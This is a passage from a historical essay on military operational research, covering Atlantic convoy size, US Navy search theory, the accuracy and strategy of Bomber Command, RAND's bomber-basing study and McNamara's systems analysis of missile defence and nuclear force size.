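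But a delayed ship still delivers its cargo and can sail again, while a sunken one delivers nothing for the rest of the war. If 100 ships each attempted ten crossings, about 78 would survive at the small convoys' loss rate and about 90 at the large convoys' rate. Waters calls this cumulative effect the vital fact about shipping and says the Admiralty did not understand it operationally until early 1943, around the time the scientists were making their case.

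After what Blackett called "some weeks of earnest argument", the Admiralty issued new orders in the spring of 1943, and convoys of up to a hundred ships were soon crossing the Atlantic. If the department began its search during the heavy losses of the previous autumn, the new orders came about half a year later. Most of the lost time came before the study and the argument, because the records went back two years and nobody had thought to sort them by convoy size.

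The American chapter's table for August 1942 to January 1943 covers 94 North Atlantic convoys, which averaged 39 ships and lost 117 of their 3,647 ships to U-boats. By a rough calculation, had the same ships sailed in convoys of sixty, the losses might have been 30 to 40 lower, or five to seven ships a month, depending on how much easier large convoys were to find. The argument inside the Admiralty may therefore have led to the loss of several ships, and the failure to ask about convoy size in 1941 or early 1942 to the loss of many times more. The calculation assumes that the Germans would not have gathered more U-boats around each of the fewer, larger convoys, so the true saving could have been smaller.

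McCue says that a dramatic reduction in convoy losses followed the change to larger convoys. Much of that reduction had other causes, because the large convoys came into use just as U-boats were becoming much less dangerous to convoys of any size. Convoy ONS5 left Liverpool on 21 April 1943 with 42 ships, close to the old ideal. U-boats sank twelve of its ships in the main battle, but the escorts' radar could find the U-boats in fog, and seven of them were lost. Dönitz, the German U-boat commander, counted the battle as a defeat, and by the end of May he had withdrawn his boats from the North Atlantic.

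In another dispute over convoy figures, Waters thought the naval staff were right and the scientist was wrong. Early in the war Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the Navy, ordered the staff to compile statistics that showed the value of an armed escort. According to Waters, they did so for some months, until Churchill's scientific adviser Frederick Lindemann made them return, over their vigorous objections, to an older method that counted ships sunk after their escort had left as losses in convoy. The older method made convoys look more dangerous than they were, and Waters believed that it led the Admiralty to let too many ships sail alone. Waters detested Lindemann and was not sure that the document recording the decision had survived, so his account calls for some caution. If it is accurate, a scientist used his authority to impose a bad method on officers who understood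 the figures better.

### Morse's group

The United States Navy took up operational research just after the Admiralty did. It had received Blackett's memorandum on scientists at headquarters, and its officers knew what British civilians had achieved against U-boats. In March 1942 the Navy asked the National Defense Research Committee, the government body that organised civilian scientists for the war, to provide scientists for its anti-submarine unit in Boston. The committee chose Philip Morse, a physicist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was working on underwater sound. According to the Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research*, his team had seven people by the beginning of May and 73 by the end of the war. Its members included actuaries from the six largest American insurance companies and a champion chess player.

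The civilian research organisation formed and paid for the Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group, and the Navy assigned the group to the headquarters of Admiral Ernest King, the fleet's commander-in-chief. The analysts therefore worked close to the man who could give the orders but did not depend on him for their salaries. Morse described the group's funding and assignment in his foreword to Sternhell and Thorndike's *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (1946), the wartime history that contains the chapter on convoys.

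The Navy showed Morse's team a room full of reports on every action against submarines, real or imagined. They read a few, talked to some officers, then said they wanted to think before reading any more. They spent about a week working out from first principles how one moving object finds another on the open sea. McCue sees a national difference in that Blackett and his colleagues looked for regularities in the data and left the theory for later, while the Americans began with a theory and used the data to fill in the numbers.

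The theory gave the group two quantities, sweep width and sweep rate, which Henry Richardson's *Search Theory* says were already established by the spring of 1942. Sweep width is the breadth of the strip of sea that a searcher effectively covers, and sweep rate is the area it covers in an hour. The group estimated sweep rates of 75 square miles an hour for a destroyer with radar, 1,000 for an aircraft with the older radar and 3,000 for an aircraft with the new microwave radar. One aircraft with microwave radar could therefore search as much sea in an hour as forty destroyers.

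### Finding faults with the sweep rate

Those figures describe what a searcher ought to achieve. To find out what it did achieve, the analysts turned round the relation that Coastal Command used to predict sightings:

operational sweep rate = (contacts × area) ÷ (hours of searching × U-boats present)

Suppose aircraft spend 1,000 hours searching 300,000 square miles that contain ten U-boats, and make ten contacts. The operational sweep rate is 10 × 300,000 ÷ (1,000 × 10), or 300 square miles an hour. An aircraft flying at 150 knots, whose crew can see a surfaced U-boat 10 miles away on either side, should cover 150 × 20, or 3,000 square miles an hour. The crews are making a tenth of the contacts they should, and the analyst can start looking for the reason.

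The group found roughly this in two of the three patrol regions it compared. U-boats spent much of their time submerged, which explained a factor of about three. Tired or badly practised lookouts probably accounted for part of the remaining factor of three. An average aircraft could fly for six months or more without sighting anything, and the group had evidence that performance at such tasks could fall below a third of its best unless crews practised in competition with one another. It estimated that spending 10 per cent of flying time on well-planned practice could make a force two to four times as effective.

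In the remaining region, aircraft did worse by a further factor of three, though they flew many hours there. U-boats were no more cautious than elsewhere, and experienced squadrons did as badly as new ones. The analysts then sorted the flying hours by distance from shore. Crews had spent three-quarters of their hours in the zone nearest the coast and less than 1 per cent in the outermost zone, where an hour's flying produced ten times as many contacts.

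The planning officers had seen that most contacts were close to shore, and might well have sent still more aircraft there. They did not have time to work out that this was because nearly all the aircraft were already there. Moving 2,000 flying hours a month to the outer zone would have multiplied the flying there by thirteen and roughly doubled the region's contacts, if the U-boats had carried on as before. The command moved some of the flying, and the U-boats in the outer zone soon became more careful, but an hour of flying there still produced about three times as many contacts as an hour near the coast.

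American submarines searching for merchant ships in two areas had an operational sweep rate close to the theoretical one, so the comparison gave their commanders no reason to suspect the lookouts or the equipment.

### How far American commanders went along

The patrol case is one of the clearer examples of American commanders accepting only part of an analysis. They had other uses for aircraft near the coast, and the analysts conceded that contacts were not the only measure of a patrol's value. The analysts told the command how many contacts it was losing by flying inshore, and the officers then decided how much of that loss to accept.

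Some American naval officers were also unenthusiastic about convoys when U-boats reached the east coast in January 1942. Early that year, in waters under American command, about 20 per cent of ships sailing alone were lost each month, against 4 per cent of those in convoy. But the Navy was so short of escorts that it could not run even small daytime convoys until Britain lent it 24 trawlers and 10 corvettes. Morse's group did not yet exist, so the officers were not rejecting its advice.

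Cases in which an American commander simply refused are harder to find. Sternhell and Thorndike deliberately assigned no credit for the work they described, and drew on informal notes and even conversations, so a reader can seldom trace a recommendation to the officer who accepted or rejected it. According to the Naval Submarine League's history, the group's projects typically took one or two months from start to implementation. But that history lists only successes, including the introduction of large Atlantic convoys, for which Blackett's department had already done the persuading.

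King continued to support operations research. In May 1943 he brought the Atlantic anti-submarine war under a single command, the Tenth Fleet, and his plans for it included a section of civilian scientists. Morse's group moved to Washington to join it that August. King later wrote that operations research had "made it possible to speed up our reaction rate in several critical cases".

### What the Americans copied

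In October 1942 the American Eighth Air Force, which had come to Britain to bomb Germany, set up an operations analysis section at its headquarters. According to the Air Ministry history, scientists from RAF Bomber Command trained the section. Findings from the two air forces could then be combined. RAF Fighter Command's scientists found that a pilot's chance of being shot down fell by a factor of about three between his first and sixth combats. A US Army Air Forces group found that experience raised a pilot's chance of shooting down the enemy by half or more.

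The Americans saved years by copying the British. The RAF took five years to get from the Biggin Hill trials of 1936 to a section at Coastal Command, and the Admiralty followed only in 1942. The US Navy had a working group about two months after asking for one. The British had already learned, in the same war against the same enemy, that scientists belonged in a headquarters, that they needed the raw combat reports, and that officers could work with them.

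In the First World War, the inventor Thomas Edison studied the statistics of German submarine attacks for the US Navy and worked out better ways to route merchant ships. As far as later writers could tell, his work had no lasting effect, and the Navy had to rediscover his methods in 1942. The U-boat danger was severe and statistics were available in both wars. In 1942 the Navy also had a British example to follow, a permanent group at headquarters, and an admiral who wanted the group's help.

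German forces never set up an equivalent, although they had able scientists and fought the same campaigns. The Air Ministry historians, writing as victors, blamed Nazi ideology and Hitler's reliance on intuition. Whatever the reason, the absence suggests that wartime pressure was not enough to make a government take up this kind of advice.

The British example did less to speed up individual decisions. Morse's analysts still had to find out for themselves that patrols were flying in the wrong place, then show the figures to officers who had other reasons to keep the patrols there. Even at the Admiralty, which housed the original British group, Blackett needed weeks of argument to change the size of a convoy.

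## The bombing of Germany: analysis contested in the same war

Blackett needed weeks to persuade the Admiralty to run larger convoys, but the Royal Navy's existence had never depended on small ones. Bombing mattered far more to the RAF. The British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), traces the RAF's creation mainly to the government's wish to bomb Germany during the First World War. Freeman Dyson, later a famous physicist, joined Bomber Command's operational research section in July 1943, at 19. In *A Failure of Intelligence* (2006), he writes that the command was absorbing about a quarter of the British war effort. An analyst who doubted the value of bombing cities was therefore challenging both the largest British investment of the war and the RAF's reason for existing.

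### Mr Butt's photographs

For the first two years of the war, Bomber Command relied largely on its crews' reports to judge its raids. Then reconnaissance photographs showed that oil plants it claimed to have put out of action were still working. Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, who became Lord Cherwell in 1941, had David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist on his staff, investigate. Bensusan-Butt examined about 650 photographs that bombers had taken as they released their bombs on 100 raids in June and July 1941, and compared the ground in each with the place the crew said they had attacked.

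Butt's report of 18 August found that only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Fandom's *Butt Report* puts the proportion at two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany and one in ten over the Ruhr, the main industrial district. About a third of crews never claimed to have reached the target, according to Weapons and Warfare, and Butt left them out. Two-thirds of one-third is 22 per cent, so only about one in five of all the bombers sent got within five miles. A circle with that radius covers 78 square miles, and most of the targets were much smaller.

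The research section that Bomber Command set up soon afterwards found out why by going through the navigators' logs for 178 sorties of 1941. On 61 per cent of them, the navigator never fixed his position. Radio fixes were wrong by an average of 20.8 miles.

Churchill was alarmed, and wrote to Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, that perhaps three-quarters of the bombs were going astray. The RAF accepted the report's findings within weeks. That same August the head of Bomber Command, Sir Richard Peirse, asked for scientists of his own, and he had them by 18 September. Fixing the problem took about three years. Gee, a radio aid that showed navigators their position, came into use in March 1942. According to the Air Ministry history, it helped raise the share of aircraft that reached the target area from 33 to 44 per cent for German coastal towns and from 23 to 29 per cent for inland targets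 outside the Ruhr. By the end of 1944, after several more inventions, 95 per cent of the bombs were falling within three miles of the aiming point.

Butt's report exposed the failure of precision bombing but left open what to do until crews could find their targets. Britain could have built fewer bombers in the meantime, or it could have picked targets too big to miss. The report became an argument for bombing whole towns, and on 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry issued a directive that authorised attacks on the residential areas of German cities. The RAF had been moving towards area bombing for some time by then, and Webster and Frankland date the shift to between March and November 1941.

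### From 14 sorties to 22 million people

Six weeks after the directive, on 30 March 1942, Cherwell sent Churchill a short minute on what such bombing could achieve. The government was then debating whether to expand the bomber force or shift resources to the army and navy. Time.Graphics' *The Cherwell Memorandum* gives the main figures:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Sorties flown by each bomber built | 14 |
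| Bombs carried on each sortie | 3 tons |
| Bombs dropped in the bomber's lifetime | about 40 tons |
| People made homeless if all 40 tons hit built-up areas | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Bombers expected from the factories by mid-1943 | 10,000 |
| People living in the 58 largest German towns | 22 million |

The fourth line implies that a ton of bombs makes 100 to 200 people homeless, a rate Cherwell took from German raids on British towns. At that rate, ten thousand bombers would make 40 to 80 million people homeless if every bomb hit a built-up area. Cherwell assumed that half would, which gives 20 to 40 million. He concluded that the RAF could displace most of the inhabitants of those 58 towns, about a third of the German population.

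The assumption that half the bombs would hit is hard to reconcile with the report Cherwell had commissioned seven months earlier. Two-thirds of the crews sent to Germany claimed to have attacked, and only a quarter of those had come within five miles of the target, or one sortie in six. Even if all of those had hit houses, the share would have been 17 per cent instead of 50, making the estimate three times too high. If only half the ground inside the five-mile circle was built up, the estimate was six times too high. Gee improved the prospects somewhat, but accuracy against inland targets remained far below 50 per cent in the first months of its use.

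Two scientists with long experience of military problems, Blackett and Sir Henry Tizard, told the government that the estimate was several times too high. Tizard had chaired the committee that sponsored British radar before the war. He expected there to be fewer bombers than Cherwell did, and a smaller share of their bombs to land on towns. He doubted that the campaign could be decisive by 1943, but told Cherwell that he did not fundamentally disagree with the bombing policy.

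Even a fifth of Cherwell's 22 million would be more than four million people without homes, and a minister might well think that worth doing. Cherwell's conclusion depended more on his expectation that losing their homes would break people's spirit, which his calculations did not test. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* notes that nobody quite knew what damaging German morale meant or how it would help win the war, and that the Blitz seemed to have strengthened British morale. At about the time of Cherwell's minute, the scientists J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman were finishing a survey of Hull and Birmingham for the government, and they found no sign of panic in either town.

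American surveyors estimated after the war that 7.5 million Germans had lost their homes, about a third of the 22 million Cherwell had forecast, and this took nearly two years longer than he had allowed. The bombing did not break the industrial workers' morale, and German weapons production kept rising into 1944. So the critics were right about the numbers, and the more important assumption, about morale, was also wrong.

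Whether the bomber offensive as a whole was worth its cost is a separate question, and people who knew it well have disagreed. In the 1998 interview *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, Dyson estimated that the damage to Germany amounted to roughly half of what Britain had spent on building the aircraft. Webster and Frankland judged that Bomber Command, feeble at first, eventually became, with the American bombers, "of decisive importance" in Germany's defeat. Their judgment covers the last year of the war, when the bombers could hit oil plants and railways.

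### Snow's villain

Most people who know about the quarrel know it from the 1960 Harvard lectures of C. P. Snow, a novelist and former government scientist. In the passage that JustQuotes reproduces, Snow says that Cherwell gave the Cabinet a paper that "laid down a strategic policy" of bombing working-class houses, because middle-class houses had too much space around them. In Snow's account, Tizard's calculations were better, but he lost because Cherwell was Churchill's friend.

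Cherwell cannot have started the policy, because squadrons were already carrying it out. The directive came out on 14 February, and the RAF burned the centre of Lübeck on the night of 28 March, two days before he signed his minute. The minute gave Churchill a figure to use against the army and navy when they asked for the bombers' share of resources. Snow also contrasts the two men too sharply, since Cherwell had pressed the question of accuracy when the RAF was relying on its crews' own reports.

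Snow's claim about access is better supported. The Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of Cherwell's papers, *LINDEMANN, Ferderick Alexander Vol2*, describes how his minutes often reached Churchill with a recommendation, or with a draft that Churchill could sign and send to the minister concerned. Tizard had to persuade people by letter, and no one in Churchill's office drafted orders for him. But even with the same access, Tizard might have changed little. In early 1942 Britain had no army on the Continent, and bombing was almost the only way it could attack Germany at home. A Cabinet that wanted to keep bombing had reason to welcome the more hopeful of the two calculations, and its members could not check either.

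### Six ships or a hundred tons of bombs

The same quarrel extended to the few types of aircraft that could close the mid-Atlantic gap in air cover, chiefly the American-built Liberator. Blackett wrote in his wartime recollections that a Liberator flying from Iceland saved at least half a dozen merchant ships in a service life of about thirty sorties. If sent to Berlin instead, he wrote, the same aircraft would drop less than 100 tons of bombs, kill perhaps two dozen people and destroy some houses.

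Cherwell would have measured the second option by the number of people made homeless. At his rate, 100 tons of bombs landing on built-up areas would make 10,000 to 20,000 people homeless. If only one ton in six landed there, as Butt's findings suggest, the figure would be about 1,700 to 3,300. There was no accepted way to weigh a ship saved against a thousand homeless Germans. In March 1943 Cherwell argued that a heavy raid on a German city would affect the war sooner than saving three or four ships out of more than 5,000. It was reasonable to raise the question of timing, but Britain depended on its shipping, and an invasion of France needed ships too. So even if Blackett had overstated the benefit by a factor of two or three, his use of the aircraft looks much better.

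Blackett remembered that the difficulty had been getting people to believe the figures. Coastal Command first flew Liberators over the Atlantic in the autumn of 1941, but early in 1943 it still had only about one squadron of the version with the longest range. After heavy convoy losses that March, the Allies found enough aircraft to close the gap by May. The delay was more than a year and a half, though Bomber Command was only partly responsible, because the American services also wanted Liberators.

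Blackett also wanted to move a large force of heavy bombers to the Bay of Biscay patrols. Slessor, who had just taken over Coastal Command, opposed him even though the command would have gained the aircraft. He thought the calculation implied more precision than anti-submarine war allowed. The scientists got what they wanted for the mid-Atlantic, where they could show that convoys with air cover had already lost fewer ships, but not for the Bay, where their case relied on a forecast.

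### What Harris's scientists could ask

Air Chief Marshal Sir Arthur Harris led Bomber Command from February 1942 and believed that bombing could defeat Germany without an invasion. His operational research section grew to 48 scientific officers and 34 assistants by 1944. Dickins, the scientist from the Biggin Hill trials, headed it and, like other section heads, could go straight to his commander. The section worked to get more bombs on the target for each aircraft lost, and within that limit it often told the command to change what it was doing.

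One of the section's earliest findings was that bombers were safer close together, because the German controllers could direct only a limited number of fighters at once. The section recommended sending at least 50 bombers an hour over the target on dark nights and 80 when the moon was high. Headquarters gave the orders "with some trepidation", and by the end of the war the rate was ten times greater. The crews disliked flying in a dense stream. They were more afraid of hitting each other than of German fighters, because they saw near-collisions on every trip and hardly ever saw a fighter.

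Dyson's first large job was to find out whether they were right. Reports of collisions over Germany were unreliable, because a single bomber breaking up in flames looks like two that have collided. But he could count the bombers that came home damaged after colliding, and he found seven. In night training over England, where investigators could examine every wreck, there were three fatal collisions for every non-fatal one. The seven non-fatal collisions over Germany therefore suggested about 21 fatal ones, which would have destroyed 42 aircraft in 60,000 sorties, or 0.07 per cent, compared with total losses of about 5 per cent. According to the Air Ministry history, the upper limit for collision losses was higher, at 0.2 per cent, and Harris closed up the streams on the basis of the section's work.

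Harris also acted quickly on a study of evasive action. Crews approaching a target often weaved to avoid anti-aircraft fire, which ruined their aim. The scientists found that an aircraft was about equally likely to be hit whether it weaved or not, and in May 1943 Harris told his groups that weaving was meaningless over a heavily defended target.

Harris was slower to act on advice about how the raids were planned. The section had long worried that the attacks were becoming predictable, because each sent one long stream of bombers to one target. It proposed splitting the force or using widely separated routes. Headquarters saw the merit of this but wanted to be sure that the old tactics no longer worked, and Harris ordered the change only early in 1944, after several bad nights. The command did not use the new tactics in two attacks that March, on Berlin and Nuremberg. According to Dyson,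 it lost 72 of 791 bombers on the first and 94 of 795 on the second. At the usual loss rate of 5 per cent, it would have lost about 80 instead of 166. Not all of the difference was due to tactics, since an unusually strong wind had scattered the bombers on the way to Berlin.

Some proposals were not adopted. Dyson and his superior, Reuben Smeed, wanted to remove two gun turrets from each bomber, which would have made it 50 miles an hour faster and cut the crew from seven to five. Even if the faster bombers had been shot down just as often, the smaller crews would have reduced deaths by two-sevenths. Dyson says that Dickins never had the courage to press this on Harris, because it went against the legend of the gunner defending his crewmates. The section also found that only 11 per cent of the men missing in Lancasters, the main British bomber, survived as prisoners, against 29 per cent in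 Halifaxes, and it suggested fitting another escape hatch. Dyson recalled that the colleague who fought for larger hatches had not got them by the end of the war.

Dyson's explanation for this is that Dickins gave Harris "information rather than advice". Blackett could threaten to resign because he was a famous physicist with a university post to go back to, and the admirals respected him as a former naval officer. Dickins, a career civil servant, had neither advantage. In the 1998 interview Dyson said that the command had needed someone to tell it that its basic strategy was wrong, and that Blackett would have done so.

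Dyson was a very junior member of the section, writing some sixty years later, and he was not in the room with Harris. The Air Ministry's official history shows Dickins's section contradicting the airmen on several points of tactics. It also contradicts Dyson about experience. Dyson compared experienced and novice crews on the same raids and found the same loss rate, a result he says the command never accepted. The official history reports that the section repeatedly named inexperience as the main contributor to losses. Among Halifax pilots who went missing in the autumn of 1942, those with fewer than three introductory trips had lasted about two operations against main targets, and those with six had lasted about eight. But a sample of missing pilots leaves out everyone who survived, so Dyson's method was better. Both findings may still be true of their own periods. By the time Dyson was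 counting, German fighters had upward-firing guns and could destroy a bomber from below before the crew saw anything. The section did not discover those guns until it was too late to counter them, which Dyson calls its greatest failure.

On strategy, the official history supports him. It states that the section "did not attempt" studies of which kinds of target to attack. Another department, at the Ministry of Home Security, estimated the effect on the German economy. A scientist at Coastal Command could measure success directly by counting sunk U-boats. His counterpart at Bomber Command counted bombs that fell within three miles of an aiming point and left others to judge whether they were bringing the end of the war closer. A raid could do badly on that count and still cause heavy damage. On one Berlin raid described in the Government of Canada's official history, only five of 468 plotted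 photographs were within three miles of the aiming point, yet the bombs destroyed 13 industrial works and more than 2,000 houses.

From November 1943 to March 1944 Harris sent 16 heavy attacks against Berlin, expecting them to knock Germany out of the war. Cloud hid the city for weeks, so Bomber Command had few photographs to judge the results by. It lost 492 bombers before Harris gave up, and production in Berlin continued to increase. A bolder man than Dickins might have protested sooner, but it is less certain that a protest would have stopped the battle, because city bombing had continued after Blackett disputed the arithmetic behind it in 1942.

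### Railways or oil

By then the Allies were preparing to invade France. Zuckerman, who had led a survey of the results of bombing in Sicily, was now scientific adviser to Air Chief Marshal Sir Trafford Leigh-Mallory, the commander of the air forces for the invasion. In January 1944 he proposed using the bombers instead for about three months of attacks on the railway centres of northern France and Belgium. Engineers could mend a broken track in a day or two. But if bombers wrecked the engine sheds, repair shops and signals at enough junctions, the whole network would lose capacity, and German reinforcements would reach Normandy late.

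General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American heavy bombers, wanted to attack synthetic oil plants. His own experts, a group of economists at the American embassy in London, pointed out that Germany's railways carried far more than the army needed, so the Germans could stop civilian traffic and keep the troop trains running. Oil came from a few plants that were hard to replace, and neither tanks nor aircraft could run without it. Harris opposed both plans, saying his crews could not hit targets as small as a railway yard at night.

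A trial could test Harris's objection. In March 1944 Bomber Command attacked and hit several French railway yards. Its own research section had calculated how many aircraft each yard would need if a few aircraft, guided by a radar system called Oboe, marked the target for the rest. The marking error was about 330 yards, close to the section's prediction. Two and a half years earlier, the same force had struggled to get within five miles of its targets.

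No trial of that kind could show whether railways or oil was the better target. Able people on each side had studied the evidence, and they disagreed about how much slack the German war economy had. General Eisenhower, the supreme commander, could not settle that question, but he was able to choose a target without doing so at a meeting on 25 March. The oil advocates conceded that their attacks would take months to affect the fighting. Eisenhower was planning a landing in early summer, and he chose the railways because bombing them offered some help in the first weeks ashore.

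The British Cabinet resisted the bombing plan for several more weeks because early estimates suggested that the raids would kill or injure tens of thousands of French civilians. Churchill appealed to Roosevelt, who declined in May to restrict the commanders. The political argument ended nearly four months after Zuckerman's proposal, with the invasion set for the start of June.

French railway traffic fell steeply before the landings. The economists later credited much of this to attacks on the Seine bridges, which had not been central to Zuckerman's plan. Spaatz had meanwhile got permission for some raids on oil plants. These began in May, and Bomber Command joined in on a large scale that autumn. By the last winter of the war, the German army and air force were running out of fuel. Both groups of experts could therefore claim to have been proved right, but neither could show what would have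 happened if Eisenhower had chosen the other plan.

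## McNamara's Pentagon: analysts with power over the budget, 1961 to 1968

Eisenhower had to choose between railways and oil before the invasion. American analysts who advised on nuclear bombers in the 1950s had no deadline to force a decision and no battle results to cite. RAND still persuaded an armed service with its study of bomber bases.

The US Air Force wanted to know how the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew its nuclear bombers, should base itself overseas. In May 1951 RAND's Charles Hitch offered the problem to Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who had just spent several years in the prefabricated housing business. Wohlstetter thought this was a routine logistics question until he had considered it over a weekend.

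SAC planned to keep most of its aircraft on 30 bases in the United States during peacetime. If war broke out, its medium bombers would fly to about 70 bases overseas and attack from there, because they could fly out only about 1,750 nautical miles and return. Soviet targets were 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles from the bases in the United States. Congress had already voted $3.5 billion for bases at home and abroad in a single year.

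*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared base systems by four distances: from the base to its targets, to the best places to enter Soviet airspace, to its own supplies, and to the airfields from which the enemy could attack it. The Strategic Air Command's plan put bases close to their targets but also close to enemy airfields. The team expected most of the force to suffer serious damage on the ground.

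Keeping the bombers in the United States and refuelling them in the air would protect them, but tankers were so expensive that the same money would buy a much smaller force. The team preferred to keep the bombers at home and have them land overseas only to refuel, so that they would spend very little time within easy reach of Soviet aircraft. Invented numbers show how the comparison worked:

| For the same budget | Bombers bought | Lost on the ground | Left to attack |
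|---|---|---|---|
| Operate from overseas bases | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Fly from the US, refuel in the air | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Fly from the US, refuel on the ground overseas | 85 | 20 | 65 |

The ranking in the last column is the one the team reached.

RAND circulated a first version of the report in March 1953. Many officers in SAC and the Air Force resisted it, and the team spent several months giving briefings to win them over. By late 1953, about two and a half years after Wohlstetter took on the question, the Air Force had accepted the main conclusion. The full report, published in April 1954, already called SAC's plan the "formerly programmed" system.

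Wohlstetter's result was hard to dismiss because, where a fact was uncertain, he tried to assume whatever favoured the existing plan. An officer who disputed one assumption would often find that correcting it made his own case worse. The recommendation was also easy to accept. SAC kept its bombers and its mission, and most of the overseas bases were already in suitable places. The Air Force had begun to adopt the refuelling idea for some units, and Wohlstetter and his colleagues thought their system would be easier to complete than the old one. RAND worked under contract to the Air Force, so the generals were taking advice from their own analysts and did not have to give way to a rival service.

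In a 1956 follow-up study, RAND looked more closely at the bases in the United States and found that new Soviet bombers, missiles or both could destroy the force there too. The team proposed more than 50 remedies, and the government eventually adopted many of them. One of the slowest to be adopted was "fail-safe", under which bombers would take off on an uncertain warning, fly to a set point and turn back unless they received an order to go on.

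Alain Enthoven, who joined RAND in 1956, did not think this kind of success was typical. In the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1968), he recalled that good studies of important problems seemed to end up in the files with no visible result. He blamed the way the Defense Department was organised. On Hitch's advice he took a year's leave in 1960 to see the Pentagon from the inside, and he was still there at the end of 1968.

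### What changed in 1961

The Defense Reorganization Act of 1958 had shifted power from the services to the Secretary of Defense. Robert McNamara, who joined from the Ford Motor Company in January 1961, used that power more fully than any earlier Secretary. According to *Civilian Control*, a chapter of *"I Made Mistakes"*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, now reported to McNamara instead of directly to the President. He sometimes overruled them even when they were unanimous, and later said that this "didn't bother me in the slightest."

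McNamara made Hitch his comptroller, and Hitch brought in Enthoven to lead a systems analysis group. Analysts who had once needed to persuade the Air Force now worked for McNamara, who approved its budget. In 1965 the group became a separate office, and Enthoven became an assistant secretary.

Until then the defence budget had listed what the department bought, such as personnel, operations and procurement, so nobody could tell from it how much the country spent on a mission such as nuclear retaliation. The Joint Chiefs recommended forces without giving their cost, while the budget staff recommended spending levels without specifying the forces they would pay for. The Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) grouped all spending by mission and projected the plan five years ahead. Draft Presidential Memoranda set out the strategy behind the planned forces. McNamara wanted foreign policy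 to determine military strategy, strategy to determine the forces, and the forces to determine the budget.

Grouping by mission exposed gaps that each service could previously ignore. In 1961 the Navy gave McNamara a careful calculation of how many missile submarines the country needed, working back from the list of targets. Enthoven remembered that the calculation never mentioned the Air Force, which then had most of the strategic nuclear weapons and could hit the same targets.

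McNamara also insisted on seeing every study done in the department. Enthoven advised against it because he feared that the services would pressure their analysts to twist the results. McNamara replied that keeping the studies honest was Enthoven's job. The same rule let the services read the office's work and look for hidden assumptions, so they had some chance of catching its mistakes.

### The missile defence that the Army wanted

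The dispute over missile defence shows how the system worked. The Army wanted to build anti-ballistic missiles to protect American cities from a Soviet attack. For its studies, it took the size and equipment of the Soviet missile force from the official intelligence estimates, which seemed the safest source available. But the intelligence agencies had assumed in those estimates that the United States would have no missile defence. The Army was therefore testing its system against missiles that the Soviet Union had not adapted to get past it, and did not mention this in its papers. Enthoven credited McNamara with noticing the problem, from calculations the analysts had done for him.

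McNamara told Enthoven and the Secretary of the Army to go through all the calculations together. Wherever they disagreed, they were to write down the evidence on each side and work out how much the disagreement affected the results. They began with dozens of disputed points, including an Army idea called preferential defence, in which commanders would wait until the Soviet missiles were on their way, give up some cities and concentrate on saving the others. Enthoven thought it impractical. The two men calculated the results with and without it, found them much the same, and stopped arguing about it.

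The Soviet response turned out to matter far more than the points people had been arguing about. The Soviet Union could make the defence ineffective by adding multiple warheads and decoys. Enthoven did not believe that anyone could calculate how likely this was, so he and the Secretary of the Army gave McNamara a table showing how well the defence would work if the Soviet Union did nothing and if it reacted in various ways. McNamara could then judge fairly easily whether it would react, because an effective American defence would take away the Soviet power to retaliate, and decoys were cheap by comparison.

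The full system was never built. But after the Joint Chiefs and members of Congress pressed for a missile defence, McNamara announced a smaller system in September 1967, designed to stop the few missiles that China was expected to have. His analysts had shown him why a large system would waste money, but they had not convinced the people who could cause him political trouble if he built nothing.

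### How many warheads were enough

The office's best-known work set a limit on the size of the nuclear force. The Kennedy administration at first favoured aiming at Soviet weapons and sparing the cities. A force planned on that principle has no obvious upper limit, because every new Soviet missile is another target. McNamara replaced it with assured destruction, which based the size of the force on how much of the Soviet Union the United States had to be able to destroy after suffering a nuclear attack. That amount was meant to be large enough to deter any Soviet government from attacking.

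McNamara's answer was 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry. Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in the same office, explained the calculation in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, in the State Department's published records, gives two points on their curve. The warheads are of one megaton, equal to a million tons of TNT, and the figures count only those that reach their targets:

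| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (about 37 million people) | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |

The first hundred warheads would destroy more than the required half of industry, but would kill too few people to meet the other requirement. Two hundred would meet both. The second hundred would add only 6 percentage points to the deaths and 13 to the industrial damage, because the first hundred would already have destroyed the largest cities. The analysts found that beyond 200, the extra damage fell sharply relative to the cost. McNamara could therefore tell a service that wanted more missiles how little damage they would add.

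The United States had to buy more warheads than it planned to deliver. If half of its force survived a Soviet attack, and two-thirds of the surviving warheads worked and got through, it needed 600 to deliver 200. If only a quarter survived, it needed 1,200. A general could accept every figure in the table and still ask for twice as many missiles by assuming that fewer would survive.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, McNamara's staff planned for bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles each to be able to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons. The total of 1,200 is about six times what the table requires. The margin was insurance in case the Soviet Union found a way to stop two of the three forces, because the third could still deliver about twice what the table requires. Enthoven defended keeping several kinds of force for this reason, since nobody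 could be sure that the bombers would take off in time.

The analysis therefore supported having a ceiling but did not determine where it should be. If McNamara had set his requirement at 15 per cent of the population, 100 delivered warheads would have been enough, and no one had evidence that losing a fifth of their people would deter the Soviet leaders but losing a seventh would not. Enthoven and Smith called the requirement a judgement by the Secretary, which the President and Congress accepted. William Kaufmann, a nuclear strategist who advised McNamara, said in 1996 that assured destruction was "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily". That motive suggests that McNamara wanted a limit before he had this argument for one, and valued the curve because it let him defend the limit in public, though it does not make the arithmetic wrong. He used the same figures in his annual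 statements to Congress.

### A cancelled bomber and a shared fighter

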